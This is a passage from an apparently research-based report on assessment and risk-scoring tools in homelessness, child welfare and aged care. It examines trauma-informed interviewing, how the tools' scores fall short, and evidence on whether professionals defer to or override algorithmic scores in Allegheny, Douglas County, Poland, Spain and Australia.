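Some of these conflicts come from rationing more than from scoring. If a city has far fewer homes than applicants and wants to house the worst off, someone has to find out how badly off each applicant is. A caseworker without a form would also have to ask about violence and illness, and would have no more homes to promise, but could stop once they had learned enough. Another Minnesota respondent argued that trauma-informed assessment includes not asking unnecessary questions. A fixed questionnaire makes that difficult because the assessor has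 to ask everything on it.

### Distress and honesty

Minnesota assessors described shame, embarrassment and clients who lied about their wellbeing because they felt labelled. They also said that people under-reported their health needs and that assessors weren't allowed to rephrase the questions to get a better answer. Other respondents had seen people try to raise their scores, including a man at a shelter who was teaching two others how to do it. These were optional open comments, so they don't show how often any of this happens. Some respondents also liked how the tool captured vulnerability, including that of families fleeing domestic violence.

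The evidence from Los Angeles is somewhat better. Between 2020 and 2023, university researchers worked there with homelessness staff and people who had been homeless to revise the VI-SPDAT, as described in the CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*. In a 2020 survey, 45 providers from 18 agencies said which barriers made the tool hardest to administer. More than two-thirds named the sensitivity of the questions, 52% named clients' trust and 44% named problems with trauma-informed practice. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

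The team then interviewed 30 providers and clients in 2021. Both groups said that assessors often used the tool at the first meeting. One interviewee explained that someone who has just arrived in a new place may still be in shock and suppress details without realising it. A client recalled not knowing that the intake conversation was an assessment, which is hard to reconcile with informed choice.

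Direct measurements of distress and honesty in scoring interviews are scarce. Neither the Minnesota survey nor the Los Angeles research measured people's distress before and after an interview, or compared what they disclosed with their medical or police records. Staff can see that someone is upset, but they can't easily tell whether the question caused it or the person was already upset about having nowhere to live. Honesty is even harder for them to judge, because a convincing lie looks the same as a truthful answer.

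This gap matters because the VI-SPDAT is used to prioritize homeless people for housing. If people with the worst histories are the least willing to talk about them to a stranger, the tool will systematically rank them too low. That seems plausible, and many staff believe it. A researcher could test it by randomly assigning people to an early or a late interview and checking their answers against hospital records.

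### What a 30-day window misses

Of the 20 people Saxena and Guha interviewed in Wisconsin, 16 (80%) said the CANS algorithm had harmed social work practice because it did not account for trauma. This complaint would apply even if every answer were honest, because CANS counts only the past 30 days of a child's behaviour.

The clearest example is a child whose severe depression returns every holiday season. Staff know roughly when it will come, but two assessments a year cover only about 60 days. If they assess the child each April and October, neither window includes December, and the crisis never appears in the scores. If they assess in January and July, the January score would include the crisis and raise the payment for the following six months, when the foster parent may already be back at work. The July score would then lower the payment before the next crisis, unless staff edited the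 score.

Staff also wanted a way to record relationships. A permanency consultant said that a child's behaviour often results from what is happening around them, and that CANS had no place to record who or what was triggering it. Suppose two children each hit a classmate three times in a month, one after every visit from a violent relative and the other when lessons get too hard. They could get the same aggression score, but the first may need a change to the visits and the second may need help at school.

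The agency's clinical therapist also said that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to face what happened to them. On CANS, this looks like a growing need, so a child could be recommended for a higher-level foster home just as therapy was starting to work, and lose a stable relationship by moving.

Caseworkers at the agency didn't know about this concern. When the researchers described it to a supervisor, the supervisor added that underlying trauma doesn't always show in behaviour, and that CANS might be measuring the wrong things altogether. Staff agreed that the tool left something out, but the therapist wanted it to capture the context of worsening behaviour, while the caseworkers wanted it to capture the underlying trauma.

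There are still good reasons to count behaviour. Foster parents have to cope with a child who doesn't sleep or who attacks other children, whatever the cause, and two people are more likely to agree on what a child did last month than on why. Trauma explanations can also be too flexible. If a therapist takes better behaviour as a sign that therapy is working and worse behaviour as a sign that the child is finally facing the trauma, nothing the child does could show that the therapy is failing. A change in the score is a useful reason to ask what is going on, but it is a mistake to treat the score as the explanation.

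The 80% figure is strong evidence that experienced staff saw a misfit between the tool and their training, but much weaker evidence about the tool's effects on children. It comes from interviews about known frustrations, conducted at an agency that had built its whole service around trauma. Nobody compared children whose placements followed CANS with similar children whose placements followed a trauma-informed assessment.

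### The 7ei tool

The same agency also had a scoring tool that staff liked. Its leaders worried that only some teams were practising trauma-informed care, so they developed the seven essential ingredients tool, or 7ei, in-house. They based the programme around it on the Neurosequential Model of Therapeutics, an approach developed by the psychiatrist Bruce Perry. The tool has seven domains:

| Domain | What the team considers |
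|---|---|
| Prevalence | What the child has been exposed to, and how hard it has been to adjust |
| Impact | How far events overwhelmed the child's ability to cope |
| Perspective shift | Whether caregivers see the link between the trauma and the child's behaviour |
| Regulation | What triggers serious loss of emotional control, and what to do about it |
| Relationships | Progress towards strong relationships, which can soften the effects of trauma |
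| Reason to be | The child's sense of identity, purpose and connection to family and culture |
| Caregiver capacity | Whether caregivers understand how much they matter, and have support |

A known holiday trigger clearly belongs under regulation in this scheme, along with a plan for dealing with it. So does the fact that a relative's visits come before each fight.

Staff discuss and score the domains in team meetings, where experienced colleagues help caseworkers and their supervisors. Only one member of each team, a supervisor or permanency consultant, learns the scoring criteria and runs the tool, so that everyone else can think about the child. One supervisor said the tool helped refocus conversations that tended to wander, and described using a child's history to explain why the child's regulation was off.

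The agency tracks the scores over time but doesn't use them to predict outcomes. If a child's regulation score starts to fall, the supervisor arranges a consultation with a clinical supervisor, and the team agrees on next steps. The agency also links case notes to the scores, so a programme director who sees a drop can read what was happening at the time. The therapist wanted something close to this from CANS, but a drop in a CANS score could lead to a decision with no discussion.

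The agency pays for continuing training in trauma-informed care and for specialist supervision, including consultations with Perry, and it gives staff time to meet. SAMHSA's *Practical Guide for Implementing a Trauma-Informed Approach* (2023) recommends assessing an organisation's readiness and capacity before it adopts a trauma-informed approach. An agency that copied the seven domains onto a form without providing the training, supervision and meeting time would probably not get the same results.

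Saxena and Guha conclude that 7ei leads to better outcomes, but their evidence is staff accounts and their own observations. Three-quarters of participants said that all decisions started from 7ei, and supervisors said it kept caseworkers thinking about trauma. This is good evidence that staff used the tool and valued it, but the study has no comparison group and no figures on whether children moved home less often or recovered faster. Staff were also describing a programme their own leaders had designed. The meetings Saxena and Guha describe are between staff, so it's unclear how far 7ei meets SAMHSA's principles of collaboration and choice.

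Comparing 7ei with CANS is also difficult because CANS sets foster parents' pay, and nothing in Saxena and Guha's account suggests that 7ei does. Staff may trust 7ei because it reflects their training, because they score it together, or because nobody loses money when a score improves. If the state started paying foster parents according to 7ei's regulation domain, caseworkers would probably come under pressure to change those scores too.

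Staff also described cases where 7ei didn't help. Even if a family completed every trauma-informed intervention and made its home safe, the district attorney's office might still oppose the child's return because of the parents' criminal history or past drug use. A supervisor complained that the lawyers, unlike caseworkers, weren't in the parents' home every month. Team meetings also can't recover what a caseworker misses during a home visit. The programme director said caseworkers have to ask the right questions and read situations on these visits, but the only people available to hire were new graduates.

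### The Los Angeles redesign

The CESTTRR team tried to make the VI-SPDAT more trauma-informed. An advisory board of 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, reworded the questions and acted out interviews to test them. The team instructs case managers not to use the tool at a first meeting. They should find a private place if possible, check that the person isn't hungry, thirsty or exhausted, and ask whether the person is comfortable with the interviewer. The script includes pauses after difficult questions and, for some questions, a promise that answering "yes" won't lead to punishment.

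The team also cut the tool from 35 items, by its own count, to 19. Its statistical analysis initially selected only nine, but community members thought important subjects were missing and asked the team to restore other items. The team reported that adding them made no meaningful difference to accuracy or fairness. Two trauma-informed ideas conflict here, since respecting people's voice meant asking roughly ten more questions than prediction required.

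In 2022 and 2023, 18 case managers from nine agencies tried the new version with 49 clients. In a phone survey afterwards, 98% of clients said they were comfortable with the process, and all said the case manager had treated them with dignity and respect. One case manager had worked with both of their clients for over a year and still learned new things about them. Case managers liked the built-in pauses because clients often hesitate to ask for a break, though one described coming out of a break straight into the question about self-harm as being "back in the trenches". Questions about HIV, substance use, self-harm and street violence remained difficult.

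These results show that case managers can use the new version and that clients don't mind it, but not that it causes less distress than the old one. The clients already knew their case managers and each received $60 for taking part, and their answers didn't decide anyone's housing. Nobody used the old tool alongside the new one, so the only comparison relied on the memories of the 30 clients who recalled taking the VI-SPDAT, just over half of whom thought the new version was better.

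The pilot also can't show whether people disclosed more, because the team didn't keep their answers. For a different part of the project, the team had already linked 71,747 older VI-SPDAT assessments to county records of hospital visits, jail stays and deaths. With consent, it could have kept the pilot answers, linked them to the same records, and checked whether clients who had been in hospital were more likely to say so.

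The team used the older records to build a new scoring system. It predicts whether someone will have an "adverse event", such as an emergency hospital visit, a mental health crisis, an arrest or death, within two years. The team measured accuracy as the chance that a person who went on to have such an event had scored higher than a person who didn't. A coin toss would get 50%. The VI-SPDAT got 54% and the new system got 60%. The VI-SPDAT was also more likely to miss vulnerable Black clients than vulnerable white ones, and the new system nearly closed that gap.

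The new system still uses the same kind of reasoning to produce a score. The highest-scoring question, worth five points, is whether police have detained the person for more than 24 hours in the past six months. Someone detained for sleeping in a doorway gets the same five points as someone detained during a flashback. That's reasonable for predicting who will end up in hospital or jail, but it gives a caseworker very little help in working out what either person needs. The team itself warns against using the score to choose a type of housing.

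### Kinder interviews and comparable scores

Several Los Angeles case managers wanted more freedom with the script. One said that reading it word for word was "just not how I talk to them". As a compromise, the CESTTRR team recommends that case managers read the questions exactly until they are comfortable enough to make minor changes. This is sensible for training, but a person's score may then depend on their interviewer's experience.

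Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025), written for a county north of San Francisco, gives assessors much more freedom. They don't have to read the questions word for word, and the guide encourages them to explain and give examples. They can come back to a question later if the person seems uncomfortable. If someone has brought a companion, the assessor should ask in private whether the companion should stay, in case the companion is an abuser. When asking about bathrooms, assessors should stress access "when you need it". That would probably have prompted Denise to mention that she has no toilet at night.

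Napa's assessors may also use what they already know about a person, which the VI-SPDAT's 2014 manual forbade. If someone mentioned multiple sclerosis at intake, the assessor can remind them of it before asking about health conditions. The person still has the final say, and the guide allows a score to be revised if evidence of a serious vulnerability emerges later. This protects people who forget or minimise their problems, but only if somebody has a record of them, so it doesn't help newcomers who have no file.

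Reminding someone of their diagnosis just before a question about health also comes close to coaching. Multnomah County forbids assessors to steer people towards answers that would raise their priority, and may bar assessors who do so from carrying out assessments. A reminder is different in principle, because it states a fact and leaves the answer open, but the person will probably guess which answer helps.

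Homebase wants its guide to produce consistent and accurate results, but these aims can conflict. A flexible interviewer may assess each person more accurately while making it harder to compare people. Suppose two women have identical needs. One scores 9 with a patient assessor who rephrases questions and returns to the hard ones, while the other scores 6 with a hurried assessor who reads the script. The 9 may be more accurate, but the second woman loses her place to someone who is no worse off.

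The CESTTRR team expects a version of this problem. It suggested giving priority for supportive housing to people who score 17 or more, about 5% of those assessed in its historical data. But those people had answered the old questions under the old conditions. The team warns that if the new interview draws out fuller answers, average scores will rise even when people's circumstances haven't changed. More people would then reach the threshold, and agencies that adopted the new practices early could move their clients up a shared queue.

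Some improvements avoid this trade-off. Clearer wording can make interviews both kinder and more consistent. One Los Angeles case manager had to rephrase the old VI-SPDAT's questions because clients looked confused, so the standard wording wasn't producing a standard interview. With the new version, the same case manager could simply read the question. Privacy and regular breaks don't make scores less comparable either, if every agency offers them.

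Waiting for trust has a bigger drawback. A Minnesota respondent who wanted assessments as late in the relationship as possible admitted that this could delay people's place on the list. People with the worst histories may be among the slowest to trust anyone, and they would wait longest. An agency could add people to the list at the first meeting and complete the score later, but it would have to ensure that nobody lost out in the meantime because their score was provisional.

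### A decision tree instead of a score

Some advocates for survivors of domestic violence want to drop the score. NYSCADV's *Determining Housing Needs for DV/SV Survivors*, a description of a 2020 webinar shared by New York's domestic violence coalition, proposes brief, focused conversations that follow a decision tree. An advocate might ask whether the survivor can safely stay in their home, then discuss options based on the answer. VAWnet's *The Decision Tree* (2021), which announces a workshop on the method, calls it survivor-driven and trauma-informed. Both describe training events without giving results, so the case for the decision tree rests for now on how well it fits the principles of trauma-informed care.

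*Choose your own Housing Pathway*, a triage script from Boston, takes a similar tone. It has staff explain why they are asking, let the person stop at any time, and say there are no right or wrong responses. An interviewer can sincerely say there are no right or wrong responses when discussing someone's options, but this would be misleading in an interview where a "yes" earns a point towards housing.

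Other guidance defends the scoring tools. *Application of the SPDAT with VAW/DV Survivors* (2020) describes how domestic violence agencies have used the VI-SPDAT family of tools successfully by dealing with safety and risk before housing. Its purpose is to share successes, so it doesn't compare the tools with an alternative. Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Housing Policy Debate*, found little documentation of what an assessment designed for survivors should include, or of how agencies should use its results to allocate housing.

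Allocation is the harder problem for the decision tree. A good conversation can establish that a survivor needs a flat at a secret address more than a place in a shelter. But if ten survivors need that flat, their conversations give the agency no common scale for choosing between them. The agency would have to decide another way, such as by waiting time, a lottery or a panel's judgement, and explain to the other nine why they didn't get it.

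## Do professionals defer to the score?

Assessors can rely on a score too much or too little. Over-reliance is the share of wrong scores that they follow, and under-reliance is the share of right scores that they reject. An agency can't calculate either rate unless it knows which scores were wrong. Overrides are easy to count, so people often use the override rate to judge whether staff defer. But assessors who behave very differently can have the same override rate.

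### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices use the same tool for 1,000 cases each, and 100 of the scores in each office are wrong. Staff in each office override 50 scores, but 45 of those overrides correct a wrong score in the first office and only 5 do in the second.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong scores corrected | 45 | 5 |
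| Right scores rejected | 5 | 45 |
| Over-reliance | 55 of 100 (55%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Under-reliance | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 140 |

The last row assumes that each case has only two possible decisions, so rejecting a wrong score always leads to the right one. Without overrides, each office would have made 100 wrong decisions. Overrides cut that to 60 in the first office and raised it to 140 in the second. The second office did no better than chance, since one score in ten was wrong and overriding 50 cases at random would have corrected about five errors.

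Even the first office followed more than half of the wrong scores, because 50 overrides can't correct 100 errors. So a low override rate can show that staff follow wrong scores, if we also know how often the tool is wrong. If staff override 5% of scores and 10% are wrong, they follow at least half of the wrong ones.

Wrong scores are hard to identify because a risk score describes a group of families with similar records. If one high-scoring family does well, that doesn't prove its score was wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in an experiment or by studying a real tool that has malfunctioned.

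### Experiments with planted errors

In the flight-simulator experiment, students with an aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives and missed far more of the events it didn't flag than students without an aid. Skitka concluded from this comparison that having the aid, rather than a general tendency to be complacent, caused students to miss the events.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that people without an automated aid outperformed people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the aid helped when it worked, so whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

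In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unflagged events and to follow wrong directives. Training about automation bias reduced only the tendency to follow wrong directives. The finding about crews matters for child welfare, where agencies often rely on team meetings to catch mistakes.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). The first had 605 participants, the second 904, and the third 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the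 experiments.

The second experiment did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice, whether from a person or an algorithm, when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities who relied partly on an algorithm had wrongly accused many parents of fraud. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

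These results don't contradict Skitka's, because the Dutch experiments compared two sources of the same advice, not people with and without an aid. Officials who follow bad advice too readily from algorithms and experts alike would show no automation bias in the Dutch design but would still over-rely on a score.

### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

A computing error in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave researchers a rare chance to study wrong scores outside the laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener recommends whether to investigate a report, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records on the family. If the score for a child's risk of entering foster care was 18 or higher, the software flagged the case for mandatory investigation, which only a supervisor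 could override.

For more than two years, some of the model's inputs were wrong, often because a database query returned zero when the true number was higher. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined 10,946 referrals from the first 17 months, comparing the score staff saw with the score the model gave once it had the right inputs. The displayed score was too low in 53% of cases, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most of the errors were small.

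Staff were clearly using the tool, so their response to wrong scores can help show whether they deferred to it. Before they had the tool, they investigated 65% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag. Once they had it, they investigated 77%. For all other cases, the rate fell from 61% to 49%.

However, staff didn't follow the scores blindly. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when the model had assessed the same risk and displayed it correctly. After investigating, the county was also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an earlier case, which suggests that the investigations were justified. The software failed to show the mandatory flag in about two-thirds of the cases that should have had one, but staff investigated those cases about as often as those that showed it.

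This is good evidence that staff noticed danger the score had missed. It doesn't show how many random errors they would catch, because these errors weren't random. Zeros in place of past events would tend to lower the scores of families with long histories, and screeners could see those histories on another screen. Like the students' instruments, the records gave them something to check the score against, which an assessor using an interview-based tool may not have.

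The evidence is less reassuring for scores that were too high. In 41 cases the software showed a mandatory flag by mistake. Staff investigated these cases more often than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues treat this as only a hint of automation bias because the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar imbalance in 14,475 referrals up to July 2018. Among cases with the same displayed score, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high. Staff may find inflated scores harder to spot, or they may prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger.

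Judges in Maryland showed the opposite imbalance in a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues, as described by Fogliato and colleagues. When officials miscalculated the recommended sentence for a violent offence, judges became more lenient if the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount it if it was too high. Perhaps people check a score more carefully when it pushes them towards the mistake they most want to avoid. Two studies are weak evidence for that idea, but it would explain why the same person can over-rely on high scores and under-rely on low ones.

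In the comparison based on the Allegheny error, a score was "wrong" only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. A score calculated correctly from the right inputs could still be misleading, for instance because the current allegation was far more serious than anything in the family's past. The comparison doesn't measure how staff handled those cases.

### Senior and newer call screeners

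Many of the staff who caught errors in Allegheny's tool had learned to make these decisions before it existed. Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether staff who started later would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 76 screeners and 28,736 referrals between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior screeners who had worked there before and after the tool was introduced, 16 were newer screeners who had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary. Among otherwise similar families, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with an increase in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 percentage points for newer ones.

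Newer screeners' decisions therefore followed the score slightly more closely. That isn't necessarily over-reliance. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were maltreated, so they couldn't judge whose decisions were better. Senior screeners also sent more cases for investigation at almost every score. Supervisors said they sometimes gave experienced staff more complex cases, so the two groups may have been looking at different kinds of families, even though the families' average scores were similar.

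Where the researchers could identify wrong scores, they found no clear difference in how senior and newer screeners responded. In cases without a mandatory flag, a displayed score that was too low was associated with an increase in investigations of about 14 percentage points for senior screeners and 15 for newer ones. Newer screeners could look up the same family records as senior ones, and researchers who later visited the office saw screeners discussing cases over their cubicle walls. The newer screeners' results may partly reflect help from senior colleagues, and an office of only newcomers might do worse.

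### Disagreement and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed it would send every case with a score of 15 or more for investigation, because the software labelled those cases high risk. They used corrected scores, so the display error didn't affect the comparison.

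| Decisions | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff made a different decision from this hypothetical policy for about 35% of Black children. They also overrode the mandatory flag for 21% of the children who had one. The cut-off of 15 produces one of the larger gaps for the tool alone, but staff decisions had a smaller gap at every cut-off the researchers tried. Fogliato and colleagues used a different sample and method and also found a smaller gap for staff with the tool (9 points) than for the tool alone (15 points). But in their data, the gap was already 9 points before staff had the tool, so it's doubtful that the tool reduced it.

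Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. Many thought the model scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, since a family that pays for private therapy appears less often in county records. In one case, a judge had asked the agency to investigate the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the case because the child wasn't at home and an investigation would achieve nothing.

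In another case, a friend reported a mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined drugs, young children, untreated dental problems and recent truancy. One or two of these wouldn't have been enough. Both screeners understood the score and had a specific reason to depart from it.

A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, because the difference in investigation rates could partly reflect real differences in need and partly reflect biased reporting. Cheng and colleagues tested decisions against whether there was a new report within two months or a foster placement within two years. On this test, the tool alone would have been right in 51.0% of cases, and staff were right in 46.5%. Staff objected that they weren't trying to predict either outcome. For example, a screener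 who learns that there is no food in the house wants to know whether the child is safe this week.

Professionals who disagree with a score can also make disparities worse. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that widened the gap between Black and white defendants. The Allegheny results come from one office with good access to records and a habit of discussing cases, so they don't show that human discretion generally makes decisions based on scores fairer.

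### Teams that decided before seeing the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of staff discussing real cases in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams meet to decide which maltreatment reports to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, from teams with and without the score.

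Teams were supposed to discuss a case and reach an initial view before opening the score. If the score matched their view, they noted this and moved on. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good." The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. Middling scores frustrated staff, because they had to choose between investigating and closing the case. A caseworker who saw a 12 called it "a very neutral number for me."

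When the score conflicted with their view, teams usually discounted it, arguing that the model gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the current report. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and decided to stick with 8. Another team closed a neglect case with a score of 19 after a caseworker pointed out that the child wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

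Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and in both cases the score led staff to look again at information they already had. In the first, a team had planned to close a physical abuse report that lacked important details, but a score of 16 prompted a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team was going to close a sexual abuse report because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case to make sure someone spoke to the family.

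Eiermann and colleagues found that staff didn't resist the score on principle. Staff followed the procedure, treated the score as a legitimate thing to discuss, and didn't describe it as a threat to their authority, but they trusted their own reading of the case more. Some of their objections were sound, since the model didn't use the current report. Others came from misunderstanding the model. For example, staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model didn't use criminal records. Training had lasted three hours, and some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

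The transcripts are strong evidence against routine deference in these meetings. They don't show whether staff were right to reject the scores, because nobody independently checked the cases. The study covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and staff knew that researchers were recording them. A statistical test found no association between scores and decisions, but with so few cases it could easily have missed a small effect. In the larger trial, according to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

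### An effect that faded

A much larger dataset comes from another county in the western United States, where the software could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this accidental difference to estimate the score's influence. Their draft covers about 130,000 records of children in referrals between 2020 and 2023, though the main analyses use far fewer. Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool.

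In one study, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk cases and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. Access had no clear effect on higher-risk cases. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though staff consulted the score more often over time. Teams may have learned to recognize low-risk cases without the score, or they may have kept opening it without paying much attention to it. Counting how often people look at a score therefore doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

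The size of these effects is uncertain. Haim and Vaithianathan present the study as comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps kept them from separating the two sessions throughout the earlier period. Mornings and afternoons also differed in the kinds of reports they received. In the raw figures, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, so the reported reduction depends on how the researchers selected and adjusted the data.

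One further result weakly suggests that professionals defer to the colour-coded label on a score. The display changed from orange to red when a case passed from high to very high risk. Cases just over that line were more likely to get a formal investigation than cases just under it, though their estimated risk was almost the same. But most of the other colour changes had no effect, and at one of them the investigation rate unexpectedly fell, so the result could be due to chance.

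Relying too little on a score can also cause harm. In a randomised trial in a similar setting, Grimon and Mills found that children had fewer hospital-recorded injuries when staff could see a score.

### Where overrides are rare

Elsewhere, staff almost never change the computer's result. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

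Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool about 3.2% of the time.

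The Polish figure is the most worrying of the three, because only a very accurate tool would justify so few changes. If one profile in twenty was wrong, clerks must have followed at least 88% of the wrong ones, even if every change they made was a correction. But nobody published the error rate needed to calculate over-reliance directly. Clerks may also have adjusted the answers during the interview, as caseworkers in Wisconsin do, and so had no need to change the result afterwards.

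The VioGén figure has a different problem. Officers can raise the risk level but can't lower it, so the 95% agreement rate includes officers who thought the level was too high but had to leave it in place. If a score is fully binding, the override rate is zero whether or not professionals agree with the score.

Prison staff rate many of the RisCanvi items themselves. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous will probably give ratings that produce a high score, and then agree with that score. In that case, the score partly summarizes the psychologist's own opinion. Allegheny's model draws on county records, so its scores are more independent of the person making the decision.

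These figures can't be compared with the 21% of mandatory flags that Allegheny's supervisors overrode to rank deference, so they don't show that Americans are more sceptical than Europeans. The Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk children and counts only decisions not to investigate them, while the Polish figure covers everyone who received a profile. The tools, the consequences and the permitted overrides also differ.

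### Other reasons for agreeing with a score

Assessors often agree with a score because they would have made the same decision without it. Fogliato and colleagues calculated the scores that Allegheny's model would have given to cases from before its introduction. Staff had already been more likely to investigate the cases with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between score and investigation rate. The correlation rose to 0.98 once staff could see the scores. Someone who looked only at the second figure would greatly overestimate the tool's influence.

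Errors can still go unnoticed if staff, like the Douglas County teams, don't question a score that matches their view. If the team and the model both underestimated a danger because the family had no previous record, the low score would make the team more confident without giving it any new evidence. The team would have made its mistake before seeing the score, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense. But the matching score would remove a reason to check further, when an independent warning might have corrected the mistake.

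Time pressure can also lead professionals to agree with the score. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a case, and Haim and Vaithianathan put the average in their county at no more than 15. Research that Fogliato and colleagues review suggests that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. Clerks who have ten minutes for each person may follow a score they don't particularly trust because they don't have time to investigate an alternative, and teaching them about automation bias wouldn't give them more time.

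Fear of blame, by contrast, depends on whether the score is high or low. If a caseworker closes a case with a score of 19 and the child later dies, the score will look like a warning that the caseworker ignored. If the caseworker investigates and finds nothing, few people outside the family will hear about it. A team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score." Researchers' explanations for the low rate of changes in Poland also included fear of trouble with supervisors, along with lack of time and a belief that the computer was objective.

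Being answerable for a decision can also make people more careful. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. A screener whose manager asks how they reached a decision has a reason to check the records, but one who only has to explain departures from the score is safest following it.

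Rules that require written reasons can create that second kind of accountability. In Allegheny, supervisors had to document their reasons for closing a case with a mandatory flag, but not for investigating one. The strongest hint that staff there followed wrong scores comes from the 41 cases with a mistaken flag. The flag changed both the information on the screen and the work needed to disagree. A screener might have believed the flag, or might have doubted it but decided not to argue with a supervisor, and in both cases an investigator would have visited the family.

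## When the assessor may not change the result: aged care in Australia

Aged care assessors in Australia fill in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm works out the level of funding. Since 1 November 2025, they have had to accept that result when they recommend ongoing help at home. Call screeners in Allegheny and job centre clerks in Poland could change a result, even if it meant extra paperwork or an argument with a supervisor.

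### What the tool calculates

The Australian health department began prototyping the IAT in 2020. In February 2021, a royal commission (a powerful form of public inquiry) recommended a single assessment process for aged care, and the IAT became the basis for it. The results now determine who gets Support at Home, a programme with numbered levels of ongoing funding. People with lower needs may instead get basic help from the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or may get no help.

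The assessor interviews the older person and enters coded answers. The tool includes 11 validated instruments, which are short tests that researchers have checked to confirm they measure what they are supposed to. They cover subjects such as memory, mobility, depression and incontinence, and the assessor uses only the ones that apply.

The algorithm then works in three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first is how well the person can manage everyday tasks. The second is how well their current help meets their needs, so two women who can't shower alone may be rated differently if one has a daughter who helps every morning. The third adds "compounding factors" that make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

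The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a statistical weight. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the IAT a rules-based algorithm, but that term fits the first two layers better than the third.

A separate algorithm assigns a priority category for Support at Home, so an older person can have one complaint about how much help they will get and another about how urgent their case is rated.

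### From trial to binding result

In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the IAT on actors playing older people and could still override the result. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It was mainly meant to collect data for refining the classification system, so it couldn't show how well the finished algorithm would work.

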